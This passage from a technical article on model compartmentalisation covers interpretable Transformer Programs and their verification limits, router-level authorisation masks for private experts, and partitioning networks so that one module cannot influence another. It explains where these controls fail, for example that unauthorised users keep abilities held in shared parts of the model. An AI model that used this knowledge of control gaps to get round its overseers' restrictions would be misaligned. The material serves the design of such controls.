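| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Counting repeats | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | Yes |

The baseline failed at almost all of a very easy task, adding numbers of only one or two digits. Changing the mix of short and long numbers and making other adjustments, such as adding training examples, raised addition accuracy to 58.48%. The final figure also required more heads and a different length of training, so no single change explains it. Sorting was less reliable than it appears in the table, because only one of the five networks Lee and colleagues trained with the final method sorted every possible input correctly.

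Much of the difficulty comes from restricting each module to a single choice. In one run on addition, the network got 90.50% of whole answers right while its heads could still blend several variables. The program Lee and colleagues extracted at that point got 14.16% right. When training continued until the choices were sharp, accuracy ended at 56.12%.

The separation allows checks that nobody can do on an ordinary language model. The program for counting repeats got every sampled test right, but an automated search found that it failed on seven copies of the number 4. Lee and colleagues read the code and found that it counted to seven correctly but had no label for the answer 7, because no training example had needed one. After they added examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

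Such checks soon become impractical. For one task, the automated search took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven, and for length eight it had not finished after eight hours. Two other programs each had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but not the whole method. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely, and even these tiny networks are near the limit of what can be analysed that way.

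### A check before the router

Another approach leaves the modules as they are and controls which of them run. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, added private experts to chosen layers of two existing mixture-of-experts models. In those layers, authorised requests use only the private experts, and all other requests use only the original public ones.

The software checks authorisation before the router picks its experts. In the earlier example, four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. If the last two are private, the software sets their scores to minus infinity for an unauthorised request, so the router can choose only from the first two. This holds even if an earlier module raises the third score to 1.5 or 1,000. The authorisation comes from the system that handles the request, so no wording in the prompt can alter it. If the authorisation is missing or malformed, the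 software denies access, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires.

Huang and Singh list what has to work:

- the services that identify users and set policy;
- the code that turns a policy into a mask;
- the router's code;
- the signed records that identify the correct model files;
- the separation of caches between requests;
- the logging that records which experts ran.

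They did not analyse what an outsider could learn from timing or memory use.

The position of the check affects how reliably it works. For comparison, Huang and Singh added an adapter, a set of extra trained weights, to the public experts and put a switch in front of it. With the switch off, parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times, compared with about 2.9 million times with it on. The private experts, by contrast, never ran without authorisation.

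Keeping a module from running does not remove an ability from the model. On one set of 100 tool-use problems, the larger model solved 56 with its public experts alone and 61 when authorised to use the private ones. On another set, it solved 51% without the private experts and 72% with them. An unauthorised user loses the private experts' contribution but keeps whatever the public experts, attention and the other shared parts can do. If an operator wanted to withhold a dangerous skill, a record showing that the private experts never ran would be good evidence that the software obeyed the policy, but the user might still get the same help from the rest of the model.

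Like ordinary routing, the check does nothing to contain an expert once it runs. An operating system that worked this way would decide which programs may start but let them all share the same memory.

### Full partition

The span veto and the private experts both work because ordinary code sets a score to minus infinity, regardless of the weights. The fixed selectors in Transformer Programs have a similar effect because the program never reads the other variables. With learned biases and trained imitations, the result depends on the weights, and none of these methods reached exactly zero.

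Developers could extend this kind of enforcement to a whole network by dividing its vector into two parts, x and y. One group of modules, A, would read and write only x, and another, B, only y. Each part would have its own normalisation. Russinovich's layer-by-layer reasoning then applies to modules. If x does not depend on y's contents after one layer, it cannot depend on them after the next, so B cannot affect A, whatever B computes.

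But A and B are then two separate models that receive the same text. An engineer could move B to another computer and A would compute the same numbers. The partition also removes the connections that could have combined information from A and B. A matrix that links all 4,096 dimensions of a vector to one another has about 16.8 million weights. Dividing the vector into two equal, unconnected parts leaves 8.4 million, and eight parts leave 2.1 million.

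A one-way connection would keep some of the benefit. If B may read x but A may not read y, A is still protected from B, and B can use A's work. However, B is not protected from A, and A receives no information from B. If A also needs something from B, the developers must decide what may cross and write code to check it. A slice of B's internal vector would be as hard to check as the hidden states that separate models might exchange.
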